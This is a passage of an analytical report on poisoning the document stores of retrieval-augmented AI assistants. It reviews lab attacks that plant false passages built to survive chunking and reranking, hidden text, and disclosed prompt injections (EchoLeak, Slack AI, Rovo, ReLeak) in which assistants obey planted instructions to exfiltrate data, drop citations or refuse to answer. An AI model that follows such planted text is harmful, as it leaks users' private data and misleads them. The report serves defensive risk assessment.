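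Removing the correct document may also make the model more likely to believe the planted one, because nothing in the prompt contradicts it. The evidence for this is indirect. *SilentRetrieval* attributes about a quarter of the attack failures it analysed to competing passages. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested outdated rather than malicious documents, which led GPT-4o to wrong answers on 16 of 66 questions and Claude on 27 of 77. Both counts fell to zero when the system preferred newer material and had a correctly dated current document. The paper cautions that this test was idealised, and its reranker never chose the current document when the dates were wrong. The test also changed the ranking rule rather than deleting documents, so it can't show how much harm a deletion would do.

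Permissions have a similar effect, because chunks that the asker can't open are excluded from the ranking. In the table's last row, the technician can't open the internal procedures that supplied three of the engineer's five chunks. Lower-ranked chunks take their places, including the planted one. The engineer and the technician can therefore type the same words on the same day, and only the technician gets the false limit. Permissions can also protect an employee who can't open the folder containing the planted document, because the system won't retrieve it for them.

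The details depend on when the system applies the filter. Microsoft's *Add a filter to a vector query in Azure AI Search* describes filtering before the search, after it, or after the system has fixed the overall top k. The last option is still in preview. Microsoft says new indexes filter before the search by default, which matches the assumption in the table.

If the system instead selects the top k chunks before filtering by permission, everyone faces the same cutoff, but some people receive fewer chunks. *Filtering vector search results*, part of the documentation for the open-source search engine OpenSearch, warns that filtering after the search may return far fewer than k results. On the maximum-pressure question, the planted chunk is in the overall top five, so a technician without permission to read the other four would receive only the passage with the false limit.

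If the system filters chunks by permission before the search, an administrator who tests the assistant from an account that can open everything is likely to underestimate the risk. The administrator's search includes every competing chunk, so the score needed for retrieval is as high as it can be for each question. A planted chunk that any customer can read may therefore appear in a customer's answers even if it never appears in the administrator's.

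## Laboratory experiments on planted documents

Most of what researchers know about planted documents comes from controlled experiments. A team assembles a RAG system from public components, adds false documents to its corpus, asks the questions those documents target, and counts how often the system gives the attacker's answer. Published success rates run from about 12% to more than 90%. The rates for one attack, PoisonedRAG, span almost that whole range because they depend heavily on how the experimenters build the rest of the system.

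### PoisonedRAG and its five texts per question

Zou and colleagues set the pattern for this research with PoisonedRAG in 2024. They took questions from three public collections: Natural Questions (real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia), HotpotQA (questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article) and MS MARCO (Bing searches paired with passages from the web). For each question, they picked a wrong answer and had a language model write text supporting it. The text had to meet the retrieval condition from the previous section and a "generation condition", that the target model gives the wrong answer after reading it. In the version for an attacker who can't see inside the system, each text combines wording that resembles the question with a passage that supports the wrong answer.

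The corpora held about 2.7 million passages for Natural Questions, 5.2 million for HotpotQA and 8.8 million for MS MARCO. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time with five planted texts per question. Five texts are about 0.0002% of a 2.7-million-passage corpus, so a tiny poisoned share does not mean that someone who asks the targeted question is safe.

The system retrieved five passages, the same as the number of planted texts. If all the planted texts reached the top five, the prompt contained no correct passage to contradict them. PoisonedRAG did much worse when later teams allowed it only one text per question. Zhurekbay and colleagues measured success rates between 25% and 73%, depending on the model and the collection. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with smaller models in *ToxicRAG* and got between 22% and 46%.

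### Attacks with a single document

Planting one document is more realistic for someone who can edit only a single wiki page. In the *DenialRAG* experiments, Zhurekbay and colleagues planted one passage for each of 100 questions from each of the same three collections. They retrieved five passages per question with Contriever, a widely used open embedding model, and tested eight language models. They kept only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack. Earlier attacks mostly avoided mentioning the correct answer, but the *DenialRAG* passages name it and give an invented reason to reject it. The system produced the attacker's answer for 31% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model and the collection.

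The average success rate was 83.5% for the four models that the researchers class as "cost-tier" and 53.2% for the four they class as frontier. Newer models were not always safer. The average was 52% on GPT-4o, 69% on GPT-5.2 and 40% on GPT-5.5. The most effective type of attack also differed between models. On GPT-5.2, a plain planted instruction worked for at least 91% of the questions in every collection. On GPT-5.5, it worked for only 53% to 57%. The strongest attack on GPT-5.5 came from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. It presents the wrong answer as a recent update, and it succeeded for 69% to 91% of the questions.

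The explanation Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest is that a capable model can check a claim about a well-known fact against what it learned in training, but can't determine from memory whether the fact has changed since then. If they are right, the advantage of frontier models may shrink on company documents. A model may well have learned how many episodes a television series had, but it probably wasn't trained on a manufacturer's pressure limits, and manuals do change. None of these experiments used private documents, so this remains a guess.

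Retrieving more passages did little to reduce the planted passage's effect. In a separate test, the researchers placed it directly in the prompt among clean passages. With 20 passages in total, it still succeeded for 93% of the questions on Mistral-7B and 83% on Llama 3.1 8B, and its position hardly mattered. This test skips retrieval, so it measures only how strongly the passage influences the two models once it is in the prompt.

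The success rates probably include some harmless answers, because the researchers counted a success whenever the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the response. A response that gave both answers and warned that the sources disagreed would therefore count as a success. Such responses seem quite likely, since the planted passage contains both answers.

Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by having a language model judge whether each response adopted the false claim. Their planted document is a longer story, up to about 220 words, in which invented events overturn the accepted answer and several institutions endorse the new one. Against four small open models, it succeeded on 86% to 91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74% to 80% from HotpotQA and 61% to 63% from MS MARCO.

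However, the corpora in this experiment were very small. The researchers indexed only the clean passages that the collections list as relevant to the 100 target questions, which came to 115 to 127 passages for Natural Questions, 200 for HotpotQA and 9,139 for MS MARCO. They then added 100 planted documents, one for each question. Planted documents therefore made up nearly half of the Natural Questions index, a third of the HotpotQA index and about 1% of the MS MARCO index. For Natural Questions, 47% of the retrieved passages were planted, about what random selection would produce. Success was lowest on MS MARCO, where at least one planted document reached the top five for 66% of the questions, compared with every question in the other two collections.

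Lu and colleagues warn against treating these results as measurements on the full collections. In a further test, they enlarged the HotpotQA corpus in steps to 100,000 passages, and their attack's success rate varied less than that of a simpler attack.

The figures are also unstable. The same combination of collection, model and retriever gave a success rate of 88% in the main comparison and 71% in a later test of different retrievers. Each number comes from one run of 100 questions, and different attacks may have been tested on different questions. The attack's success rate was at most 11 percentage points higher than that of the next-best attack, so the ranking could easily change in another run.

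### Several weak documents

In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) spread one false claim across five documents. Each was a paragraph of about 120 words in a neutral reference style, and by default only 19 to 29 of those words served the attack. Some of the documents only hinted at the claim or presented it as background. They were designed so that a reviewer would find little wrong with any one of them, but a model that read several together would draw the false conclusion.

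The team ran 100 matched pairs of questions from HotpotQA and MS MARCO through 108 system configurations that differed in collection, retriever, number of retrieved passages, number of databases and model. They then used regression to estimate each choice's average effect on the success rate.

Retrieving five passages instead of two raised the success rate by 7.6 percentage points. This differs from the *DenialRAG* result, which makes sense because one persuasive passage is effective regardless of how many others surround it, while weak documents have to appear together, and retrieving more passages lets more of them into the prompt. A company that retrieves more passages to give its assistant more context may be making this kind of attack easier.

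Adding a second database with a clean copy of the same collection lowered the attack's success rate by 8.4 points. When the attacker had poisoned the second database too, the rate rose by 11.0 points, which more than cancelled the benefit. Similarly, if the manufacturer kept the same manuals in a wiki and on a shared drive, a false edit in the wiki would have to compete with the correct text on the drive, unless the attacker could edit both or someone copied the altered page across.

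The choice of model mattered about as much. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a success rate 8.8 points higher than Meta's Llama 4 Scout and declined to answer less often. A retriever that follows links between related documents lowered the success rate by 6.4 points compared with keyword search.

Pereira and colleagues also scored how openly the planted documents revealed their purpose, and most of the text was rated as normal. This is weak evidence that a real scanner would miss the documents, because the researchers designed the scoring system themselves and it gives the most points to sentences that state the false claim outright, which the attack mostly avoids. Spreading the claim also has a drawback for the attacker, who has to make five edits without anyone noticing and may leave five entries in the page histories.

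### Text that human readers can't see

In most of these experiments, researchers add plain text to the corpus. A company's connector usually has to extract the text from a file first, and it may extract words that no human reader would see. For example, a web page's display instructions can hide part of its text, and software that ignores those instructions will extract the hidden part too.

*Confundo* demonstrates this with the homepage of a fictitious academic. The researchers added false text to the page's source code and hid it with an ordinary styling feature, so the page looked the same in a browser. Before the change, a RAG system that had scraped the page answered 40 questions about the academic correctly. Afterwards it answered only two of them correctly. The researchers present the technique as a way for website owners to protect their content from unauthorised scraping. Hidden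 text could have the same effect in a vendor's web manual or a wiki export if the connector's parser also ignores display settings.

*The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, a 2025 study, applied 19 techniques for hiding or altering text to Word, HTML and PDF files and ran the files through five popular document loaders. The manipulation worked in 74.4% of 357 test cases.

Hidden text undermines the spot check in the manufacturer's example because the employee would look at the displayed page, while the assistant reads the extracted text. To find a hidden passage, the employee would have to read the parser's output.

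### How chunking breaks up planted text

Simple experiments put the planted text into the index in one piece. A production system divides documents into chunks before indexing them, and a chunk boundary can split the planted passage. One chunk might then contain the words that match the question while the next contains the false claim, and neither chunk alone would be much use to the attacker.

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured this loss with a "signal retention rate":

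SRR(φ, D, q) = max_{c ∈ φ(D)} s(q, c) / s(q, D),

where D is the planted document, φ is the rule that divides it into chunks, c is one of those chunks, and s is the similarity to the question q. The rate compares the best chunk's score with the score that the whole document would have received. If a planted document about pump pressure scores 0.80 as a whole and its best chunk scores 0.56, the rate is 0.70. Nie and colleagues use 0.70 as a survival threshold because, in their tests, rerankers reliably selected chunks that retained at least that much.

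They calculated the rate for 100 documents aimed at Natural Questions. With chunks of 128 characters, the median for PoisonedRAG was 0.319, and all of its documents fell below the threshold. Two more recent attacks did about as badly. The team then built their own attack, which accounts for chunking by testing a draft against various chunk sizes and boundaries and favouring text in which each piece makes sense by itself. Its median was 0.807, and only 7% of its documents fell below the threshold.

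However, a chunk of 128 characters holds only about 20 words, often less than a full sentence, whereas the system in *Confundo* uses chunks of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. When Nie and colleagues increased the chunk size to 512 characters, PoisonedRAG's median rose to about 0.71, just above the threshold. A company with longer chunks should therefore expect less accidental protection than in the test that produced the 0.319.

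That figure also seems low, because PoisonedRAG's texts for an attacker without inside access include the target question itself, and a typical question from the collection would fit within 128 characters. At least one chunk should closely resemble the question, unless a boundary splits it. Another team would need to repeat the measurement before anyone relied on the exact medians.

Longer chunks help only some attacks. The texts in *Confundo* average about 31 words, and their success rate fell slightly as chunks grew, because the surrounding text diluted them. Some older attacks in the same test did better with larger chunks, which were less likely to split their longer texts.

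### How rerankers demote it

If the system has a reranker, a planted chunk that the retriever returns must also rank highly there. A chunk can score well with the retriever just by being about the right subject, but a reranker tends to give higher scores to chunks that answer the question by themselves. Half of a planted passage may contain all the right vocabulary without answering the question.

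Nie and colleagues tested the same attacks on six language models and all three question collections, first with a retriever alone and then with chunking and reranking added. The table also includes the two more recent attacks, Joint-GCG and The RAG Paradox. Success rates are given as ranges across all models and collections.

| Attack | Median signal retention, 128-character chunks | Success with retriever only | Success with chunking and reranking |
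|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 0.319 | 84–93% | 12–17% |
| The RAG Paradox | 0.343 | 85–94% | 14–24% |
| Joint-GCG | 0.297 | 88–96% | 27–37% |
| Chunk-aware attack | 0.807 | 90–96% | 89–96% |

Ordinary parts of a RAG system, designed only to improve search results, protected against the three older attacks. But the protection disappeared once the attacker prepared for it.

The comparison favours the chunk-aware attack because the attacker wrote its text using stand-in models from the same family as the target's, and could check how a reranker would score each draft. An outsider who doesn't know which reranker a company uses might do worse. Nie and colleagues say that a generic reranker is a good enough substitute, at least for targets with a similar architecture.

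The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. Success against GPT-4o on Natural Questions fell from 92% to 56% without the part that deals with reranking, and to 43% without the part that keeps each chunk coherent. By these numbers, coherence mattered more than reranking, although the paper's discussion calls reranking the most important factor.

An alternative called late chunking gave some protection even against this attack. It computes embeddings for the whole document before splitting it, so each chunk's embedding also reflects the surrounding text. With 128-character chunks, it reduced the attack's success rate from above 80% to between 70% and 77%.

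*Confundo* seems to contradict these findings, as it reports that reranking had "limited impact". Its attack still succeeded for 78% of the questions with a reranker, compared with 88% in the main test. Part of the explanation is that this attack is also designed to account for chunking. The experiments also appear to use their rerankers differently. In *Confundo*, the reranker reorders the passages that the system has already retrieved, and the model then reads them. In the experiments of Nie and colleagues, it picks a smaller set, so a low-ranked chunk never reaches the model. The reranker in the product-search experiment by Yin and colleagues also made a selection. An operator who relies on a reranker for protection should therefore check that it discards passages and doesn't just reorder them.

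### When users rephrase the question

Many attacks are designed for one exact wording of a question, but real users rarely type that wording. A technician might ask for a pump's "maximum pressure", its "pressure rating" or "how many bar it can take".

*Confundo* tested this on a system that split documents into 128-token chunks and passed the top three to the model. The questions came from collections about Harry Potter, news articles and scanned documents. With Llama 3 8B, the best of four earlier attacks succeeded on only 54% of the Harry Potter questions, even when the questions had the expected wording. Rephrasing them reduced the earlier attacks' success by a further 40% to 50%.

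The researchers then trained a small language model to write planted text that would survive these conditions. They rewarded it for text that still worked after the question was reworded or the text was cut in two at a random point. The resulting text succeeded for 88% of the same questions and lost only 7% when the questions were rephrased. Without the training for realistic pipelines, success dropped to about 60%, so this training accounts for much of the improvement.

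An attacker can use modest equipment. The writing model has 0.6 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, and was trained against an equally small stand-in for the target. Its texts still fooled much larger models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with success rates between 86% and 92%. It also worked, though less well, on questions it had not seen in training. For questions about news articles, for example, the success rate fell from 83% to 74%.

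Planted documents also biased one model's answers to controversial questions that have no standard answer, raising the share of negative responses from 6% to 60%. Methods that other researchers had designed specifically to bias opinions raised it to 10% at most. A test set with right and wrong answers would not detect this kind of shift. For example, a vendor's export could slant a support assistant against a competitor's parts even if every fact in the assistant's answers were correct.

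### Imported software manuals

*ImportSnare* (2025) is the experiment closest to the bulk-import route. It studies coding assistants that look up software manuals before they write code. Programmers usually use packages that other people have published, and the researchers planted manuals that steer the assistant towards a malicious package with a plausible name. If a developer installs the package, the attacker's code runs on the developer's machine.

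The researchers tested the attack on Python, Rust and JavaScript. It succeeded more than half the time for popular Python libraries such as matplotlib, which draws charts. It could work even when only 0.01% of the documents were poisoned, less than half the share in the manufacturer's vendor export.

This attack works only if the model relies on the manual and the developer then trusts its contents. A careful developer might look up an unfamiliar package before installing it. But the consequences are more serious than those of a wrong answer about a warranty, because the developer's machine may contain passwords and have access to other systems.

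### From public benchmarks to a company's corpus

Most of these attackers know the question in advance, but the one in *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) does not. This attacker starts from a genuine document, uses a language model to generate questions that various kinds of users might ask about it, and writes one altered version that covers those questions. The researchers then test that version with the collection's original questions, which the attacker has not seen, and report that the attack was more effective than earlier ones. A guest who alters an installation guide is in a similar position, because they don't know who will consult it or how those readers will phrase their questions.

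Chen and colleagues also criticise the usual question collections. Most questions in Natural Questions and HotpotQA ask for short facts, whereas production systems often hold long, dense documents. The team therefore used three specialised collections with longer documents, including one on biomedicine and one on finance. This is an improvement, but the documents are public, and a language model may have seen some of them in training. Company corpora also contain drafts, superseded editions and near-copies. These could crowd out a planted passage or make a false "update" more believable, and the benchmarks don't show which effect is stronger.

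All of these experiments assume that the attacker can get a document into the corpus. Lu and colleagues state that who has such access in a real deployment is outside the scope of their work. The success rates therefore apply only after the document has been planted, and they are the same whether planting it requires a customer login or a stolen administrator account.

The experiments also leave out permissions. Every simulated user can retrieve every document, so none of them is in the position of the outside technician in the previous section, who retrieved a planted passage that an engineer with full access did not. The experiments don't include sync jobs either. The researchers build an index, add the planted documents and ask their questions before anyone edits or deletes anything. The experiments therefore can't show how long a planted passage would last in a corpus that changes every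 night, or whether the next edition of a manual would push it out of the results.

Finally, the researchers always ask the targeted question. If users at the manufacturer asked it as often as the triggering questions in the previous section, it would come up about 45 times before the next vendor export. At PoisonedRAG's original success rate of 90%, the assistant would give about 40 wrong answers. At the 12% to 17% that Nie and colleagues measured with chunking and reranking, it would give between five and eight. If users asked the question ten times as often, even a 12% success rate would produce more than 50 wrong answers.

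## Attacks demonstrated on deployed assistants

The experiments in the previous section ran on systems the researchers had built themselves. Other researchers have attacked the commercial assistants that companies use, with the vendors' protections in place. They planted instructions in documents, messages, emails and calendar invitations, then asked the assistant an ordinary question.

Most of these attacks are designed to steal data rather than mislead anyone. Theft works only if the model follows the planted instruction and the data can be sent out, for example in a web address that some software then opens. A planted falsehood can mislead an employee without any data being sent out, because the employee reads it on the screen.

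How the assistant got the planted text also determines what a demonstration tests. If software had already copied the text into an index, the demonstration tests the route a sync job uses to fill a retrieval corpus. If the assistant fetched the text live, or the user uploaded it, the demonstration tests only what the model does once the text is in its prompt. Attacks that arrive in a crafted link, such as Varonis' *RovoBlast* and the one in The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, fall outside the subject because they don't require planting anything in a document store.

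### A false sales report in SharePoint

RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *ConfusedPilot*, tested Microsoft 365 Copilot on files in SharePoint. Their attacker is a dishonest employee who can save a document to the company drive and share it with colleagues, but has no rights over the victim's other files and can't change what the victim types.

The test used an invented company that sells fleece jackets. A regional manager writes a genuine report that sales rose in three areas and recommends expansion. A saleswoman then saves another report, in which she claims that sales fell and that the company should pull out. The attack is triggered when the sales director asks Copilot about fleece jacket sales in the region.

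The first attempt failed because Copilot gave both versions and linked to both reports. The director would probably have noticed the conflict and asked who wrote the second report. A planted falsehood is weaker when the genuine document is retrieved too. The passages in *DenialRAG* overcame this with arguments against the correct answer, whereas RoyChowdhury and colleagues added planted instructions.

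They tried three kinds of instruction in the false report. One was a claim that the false report took priority, and Copilot then described only the fall in sales. This instruction had the same effect at the beginning, middle or end of the document. Another told Copilot to leave out the citation, which removed the director's link to the source, though a careful reader might distrust an answer without one. The third made the false report look like restricted material, and Copilot refused to answer the question even though the genuine report was still available. A guest on the manufacturer's shared drive might use the same method to stop the support assistant from discussing a known fault, without stating anything false.

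The false report in the paper puts sales in the northern area at $1.1 million, but the printed answer supposedly drawn from it gives the genuine figure of $11.1 million, along with the false claim of a 65% fall. The other two areas show the same mixture. Either the researchers made copying errors or Copilot combined the two reports, in which case the instruction did not fully suppress the genuine one.

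RoyChowdhury and colleagues also measured how soon a planted document took effect, by asking the same question repeatedly until the answer changed. With one planted document among 100 genuine ones on the subject, Copilot began to give only the false version after 74 seconds. With 50 among 500, it took 406 seconds. In separate tests, the refusals took longer, between 284 and 712 seconds.

The paper attributes these delays to indexing, but indexing can't fully explain them. With one planted document among 100, the refusal took 284 seconds to appear and the false version only 74, yet a file's wording shouldn't affect how quickly software indexes it. Perhaps Copilot didn't follow the instructions every time, so the delays include some failed attempts. The paper reports no success rates that would settle this. The delay also rose from 336 to 587 seconds when the attacker could open only half of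 the genuine documents, and the paper doesn't explain why the attacker's read access should matter.

### What happened after deletion

In another test, the attacker deleted the false report before the director asked about sales. Copilot still used the report in its answer and cited it with a dead link. The director could not have opened the source to check it, although an administrator might have been able to trace the file through SharePoint's logs.

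Copilot kept using the planted text for only about 42 seconds after the researchers deleted the file, and for about 74 seconds if they removed the text but kept the file. When they repeated the test with genuine confidential content, the times were 164 and 183 seconds. The paper does not explain why genuine content lasted longer.

Mandy (2024), in *ConfusedPilot*, an article for the security company Symmetry Systems, makes the danger sound more lasting, warning that false information could persist after its removal and lead to a series of poor decisions over time. At the manufacturer's rate of 5,000 questions a day, two or three questions would arrive in 42 seconds and about eleven in 183 seconds, and nearly all of them would be about other topics.

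However, the measured times apply to files inside Microsoft 365, where Microsoft runs both the document store and the index. Microsoft's synced connectors for outside systems keep deleted items until the next full crawl, so a company that feeds Copilot from Confluence or Salesforce can't assume a deleted page will disappear within minutes.

False text can also outlast the original if somebody copies it. If the director pastes Copilot's answer into a planning memo and saves the memo to SharePoint, Copilot can index the memo and quote it to other people, even after someone deletes the saleswoman's report. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe this chain and report combining two of their attacks, but they did not measure how far a falsehood spreads. In their timing tests, Copilot could write the planted text into a new document for about 39 seconds after they had edited it out of the original,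 but not after they had deleted the file.

According to Mandy, Microsoft contacted the team after a presentation at the DEF CON security conference. Neither the article nor the paper reports a fix. The underlying causes would be hard to patch. RoyChowdhury and colleagues point out that periodic indexing speeds up answers, and that a model forbidden to follow any instruction in a retrieved document couldn't use a tutorial.

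Mandy also claims that the attack affects all major RAG implementations, but the researchers tested only Copilot. Symmetry's chief executive, Mohit Tiwari, co-wrote the paper, and the article recommends buying the type of data-security product that Symmetry sells.

### Chat messages, emails and shared files

Slack AI answers questions using the messages in a company's Slack workspace. When PromptArmor, an AI security firm, tested it in August 2024, the assistant searched the user's private channels and every public channel, including ones the user had never joined. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attacker with an ordinary account who posts an instruction in a public channel. A developer has stored an API key in a private channel that the attacker can't open. When the developer asks Slack AI about the key, the assistant retrieves both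 messages and, following the instruction, offers a link with the key in its URL. Clicking the link sends the key to the attacker.

Slack first replied to PromptArmor that all members can search public channels and that this is "intended behavior". Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, took this to mean that Slack did not yet understand the problem. The reply missed the point, since PromptArmor had complained that the assistant obeyed a public message, not that people could read it.

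Slack announced a patch the day after PromptArmor published its findings, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*. Dark Reading's *Slack Patches AI Bug That Let Attackers Steal Data From Private Channels* reports that Slack said the flaw applied only in "very limited and specific circumstances" and that the company had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. Since Slack had defended the wide search as a feature, members could presumably still post text that their colleagues' assistants would retrieve after the patch.

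An employee's mailbox is more exposed than a Slack workspace, because almost anyone can send an email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that begins with a single email from an outsider, containing an instruction for Copilot. When the employee later asks a question that leads Copilot to retrieve the email, the instruction makes Copilot collect private material and send it out inside a web address. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack could reach any data in Copilot's context, meaning whatever Copilot had gathered to answer the question. Aim Labs, the research group that found the flaw, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft patched it by May.

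Researchers call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. But someone still has to ask Copilot a question, and Copilot has to retrieve the email when answering it. To enlarge the set of triggering questions, Aim Labs suggested a long email that covers many workplace subjects, so that at least one chunk would match a likely question.

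Google's Gemini Enterprise had a similar flaw, which the security company Noma named GeminiJack and disclosed in December 2025. An outsider could hide an instruction in a shared Google document, an invitation or an email. If an employee's routine search, such as one about budgets, retrieved the instruction, the assistant would search the company's connected Google sources and leak what it found through an image request. Google changed how the product works with its retrieval and indexing systems, but an outsider's document can still enter the index if the company chooses to index shared documents.

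### Invitations and uploaded files

In January 2026, Miggo Security disclosed an attack in which an attacker could plant text in the description of a calendar invitation and send it to the target. According to The Hacker News, the text did nothing until the user asked Google's Gemini about their schedule, such as whether they had meetings on Tuesday. Gemini then wrote a summary of the user's private meetings into a new calendar event and gave the user a harmless reply. In many companies' calendar configurations, the attacker could see the new event. Blocking suspicious web addresses would not have stopped the attack, because the data never had to go to an outside website. Google fixed the flaw after Miggo reported it.

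This attack is more practical than most because questions about meetings trigger it, and people ask those very often. A question about a pump's pressure limit may come up once in 10,000 questions.

In 2025, the security firm Zenity demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT that used one poisoned document to take data from a linked Google Drive account. Zenity said that someone could share the document with the victim, or the victim could upload it, and that the attack starts when the victim asks ChatGPT to work with it. According to OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents*, a short entry in a monitoring database, OpenAI mitigated the issue after the researchers disclosed it. The mitigation addressed the reported method of extracting data, not prompt injection in general.

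The OECD entry, an AI-generated summary, suggests that the demonstration may count as "realized harm", although it names no victim outside the researchers' own test. Anyone using database entries to estimate how often such attacks happen should check for demonstrations like this one.

*Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes PromptArmor's 2026 test of Rovo, the assistant in Atlassian's Jira and Confluence. The user finds a guide to organising tickets, uploads it to Rovo and asks for help with a Jira backlog. A hidden instruction in the guide makes Rovo collect tickets and Confluence pages and send them to the attacker's website by opening a web address. The user sees sensible suggestions for the tickets, and the chat history shows no sign of the theft.

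According to PromptArmor, the attack also worked after an administrator had turned off web search for the whole organisation, because that setting did not remove the separate tool that opens web pages. This may be the report's most useful finding for companies that rely on such settings, since an administrator could reasonably have expected the switch to block outside websites. The Hacker News (2026) notes that only PromptArmor has reported this bypass.

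PromptArmor told Atlassian about the flaw on 23 May. Atlassian assigned a case number two days later, but PromptArmor says it followed up twice and heard nothing more. The flaw was still open when PromptArmor published its report on 5 August, and The Hacker News could not confirm a later fix. Atlassian's fix for the Varonis attack addressed a different route.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot after EchoLeak

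Researchers have broken into Copilot's data several times since Microsoft patched EchoLeak. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes another chain of flaws, which Microsoft has also patched. On 3 December 2026, members of the team that discovered EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, published three more attacks under the name ReLeak.

In ReLeak, as in EchoLeak, an outsider emails an employee, and the attack begins when Copilot processes the email during a normal request. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Microsoft's protections against planted instructions failed to stop it. The researchers found three ways to get data out. In the first, Copilot put the data into an image's address, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, fetched the image. In the second, Copilot created a file containing such an address, and Microsoft's background software opened it. The third used Copilot's tool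 for running code, which should have had no access to outside networks. Each worked separately, but the researchers did not show all three working together.

Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that Cato notified Microsoft of the flaws between 29 July and 20 August and that Microsoft patched them between 17 September and 15 November. If the first flaw reported was the last one patched, customers could have been exposed to it for up to 109 days after Microsoft learned of it. Cato said it knew of no affected customers.

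The repeated discoveries are good evidence that the basic weakness survived the earlier fixes. Almost two years after Aim Labs first reported the problem, an outsider's email could still make Copilot act on its contents. The flaws in ReLeak concern ways for data to get out, and closing one of them does not stop the model from acting on an email. Willison observed in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025) that a dozen products had already shown the same pattern of private data, malicious text and a route out. Removing the route out and limiting what the assistant can do are sensible remedies for theft, but they do not help a technician who reads a false pressure limit.

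ReLeak's image method hides data in a web address, as EchoLeak's did, but it passed through a different service, and the other two methods used features that give Copilot more ways to act. The discoveries therefore do not show that the EchoLeak patch failed. Cato concludes that Microsoft has made "too little progress". This is fair for the handling of untrusted text but hard to judge for the product as a whole, because Copilot now has more tools than it did in early 2025 and the team attacking it has had more practice.

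These demonstrations also do not show that Copilot is less safe than its competitors. Copilot has many business users and Microsoft pays attention to reported flaws, so researchers have good reasons to keep testing it. A less popular assistant may have no published flaws only because fewer people have looked for them.

### How much of this tests a sync job

| Demonstration | Where the planted text was | How the assistant reached it | Vendor's response |
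|---|---|---|---|
| ConfusedPilot (2024) | SharePoint document | Index | Contacted the team; no fix reported |
| Slack AI (2024) | Message in a public channel | Probably an index | Patched |
| EchoLeak (2025) | Email | Probably an index | Patched |
| ChatGPT Connectors (2025) | Document | Upload or shared Drive file | Mitigated |
| GeminiJack (2025) | Shared document, invitation or email | Index | Changed retrieval and indexing |
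| Gemini calendar (2026) | Calendar invitation | Probably live | Fixed |
| Rovo (2026) | File | Upload | No fix by 5 August 2026 |
| ReLeak (2026) | Email | Probably an index | Patched |

ConfusedPilot provides the clearest evidence of an index, because Copilot quoted a deleted file, which it could not have done without a stored copy. The classification of the Slack AI attack is based on PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, which states that the assistant had added the attacker's message to its RAG database. Reports on the two email attacks describe retrieval from the mailbox but don't establish exactly when Copilot indexed the email.

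Even the indexed cases mostly involve content already in the assistant vendor's own products, such as SharePoint files in Copilot or messages in Slack. None of the eight demonstrations used a vendor's bulk import or followed a poisoned page from one company's wiki through a scheduled connector into another company's assistant. PromptArmor says an attacker could also plant the Rovo instruction in support tickets or third-party connectors, which is plausible, but the firm demonstrated only the upload.

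The case against sync connectors rests on product documentation, which describes connectors copying changed text without mentioning any check for deception, and on demonstrations in which assistants obey hostile text they retrieve. An attack that combines the two steps would very likely work, but a connector might strip out hidden text during parsing, or chunking might separate an instruction from the words that match the question. Testing the full route would show how often that happens.

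### One success and an unknown number of attempts

The researchers in these cases chose the target, wrote the planted text, set up the files and asked the triggering question. In the Slack test, the developer had left a key in a private channel and then asked about that key. This is a reasonable way to prove that a flaw exists, but it provides little evidence of how often an attack would succeed against a company the attacker doesn't know.

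The number of failed attempts matters too. If an attack works on the only attempt, one can be 95% confident that its success rate under the same conditions is above 5%. If it works once in 200 attempts, the same calculation guarantees only a rate above about 0.026%, because

1 − (1 − 0.00026)^200 ≈ 0.05.

A video of one successful attempt doesn't show how often the attack works. For ReLeak, the researchers used AI agents to generate and test malicious prompts, which makes it possible to try many with little effort. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't report how many prompts failed. An attacker could use agents in the same way, so a low success rate per attempt would offer little protection if the attacker can send unlimited emails.

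Most of these reports come from security firms that also sell protection. PromptArmor's report on Rovo, for example, ends with an advertisement for its monitoring service. Such firms have little reason to write about the assistants they failed to break. Their findings are not necessarily wrong, and a vendor's patch gives some independent confirmation that a flaw was real. Slack AI, EchoLeak and ReLeak have that confirmation, but for Rovo, Atlassian's case number shows only that it received the report.

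The absence of known victims is only weak evidence that criminals haven't used these attacks. Slack and Cato both said they knew of none, but a victim of the Rovo attack would see nothing unusual in the chat, and a Gemini user would have to notice an extra calendar event to detect the attack. Investigators need records from outside the demonstrations to find out whether criminals have used these routes.

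## Incidents and counts from the field

Security researchers have searched the public web for instructions planted for AI systems, which gives some idea of how many people already write them. Investigators have also reconstructed a large break-in at a company whose software connects to its customers' business systems, showing how much an intruder can reach through a trusted integration. Neither the searches nor the break-in directly concerns a poisoned retrieval corpus.

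### Counting planted instructions on the web

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month. Google looked for phrases that often appear in planted instructions, used Gemini to judge the intent of each match, and had people review the results. The number of malicious instructions rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

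Google gives no totals, so the increase is hard to interpret. It could easily be chance if cases rose from 25 to 33, but not if they rose from 2,500 to 3,300. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of each snapshot. A snapshot of three billion pages would contain 50% more cases than one of two billion even if planted instructions were equally common in both.

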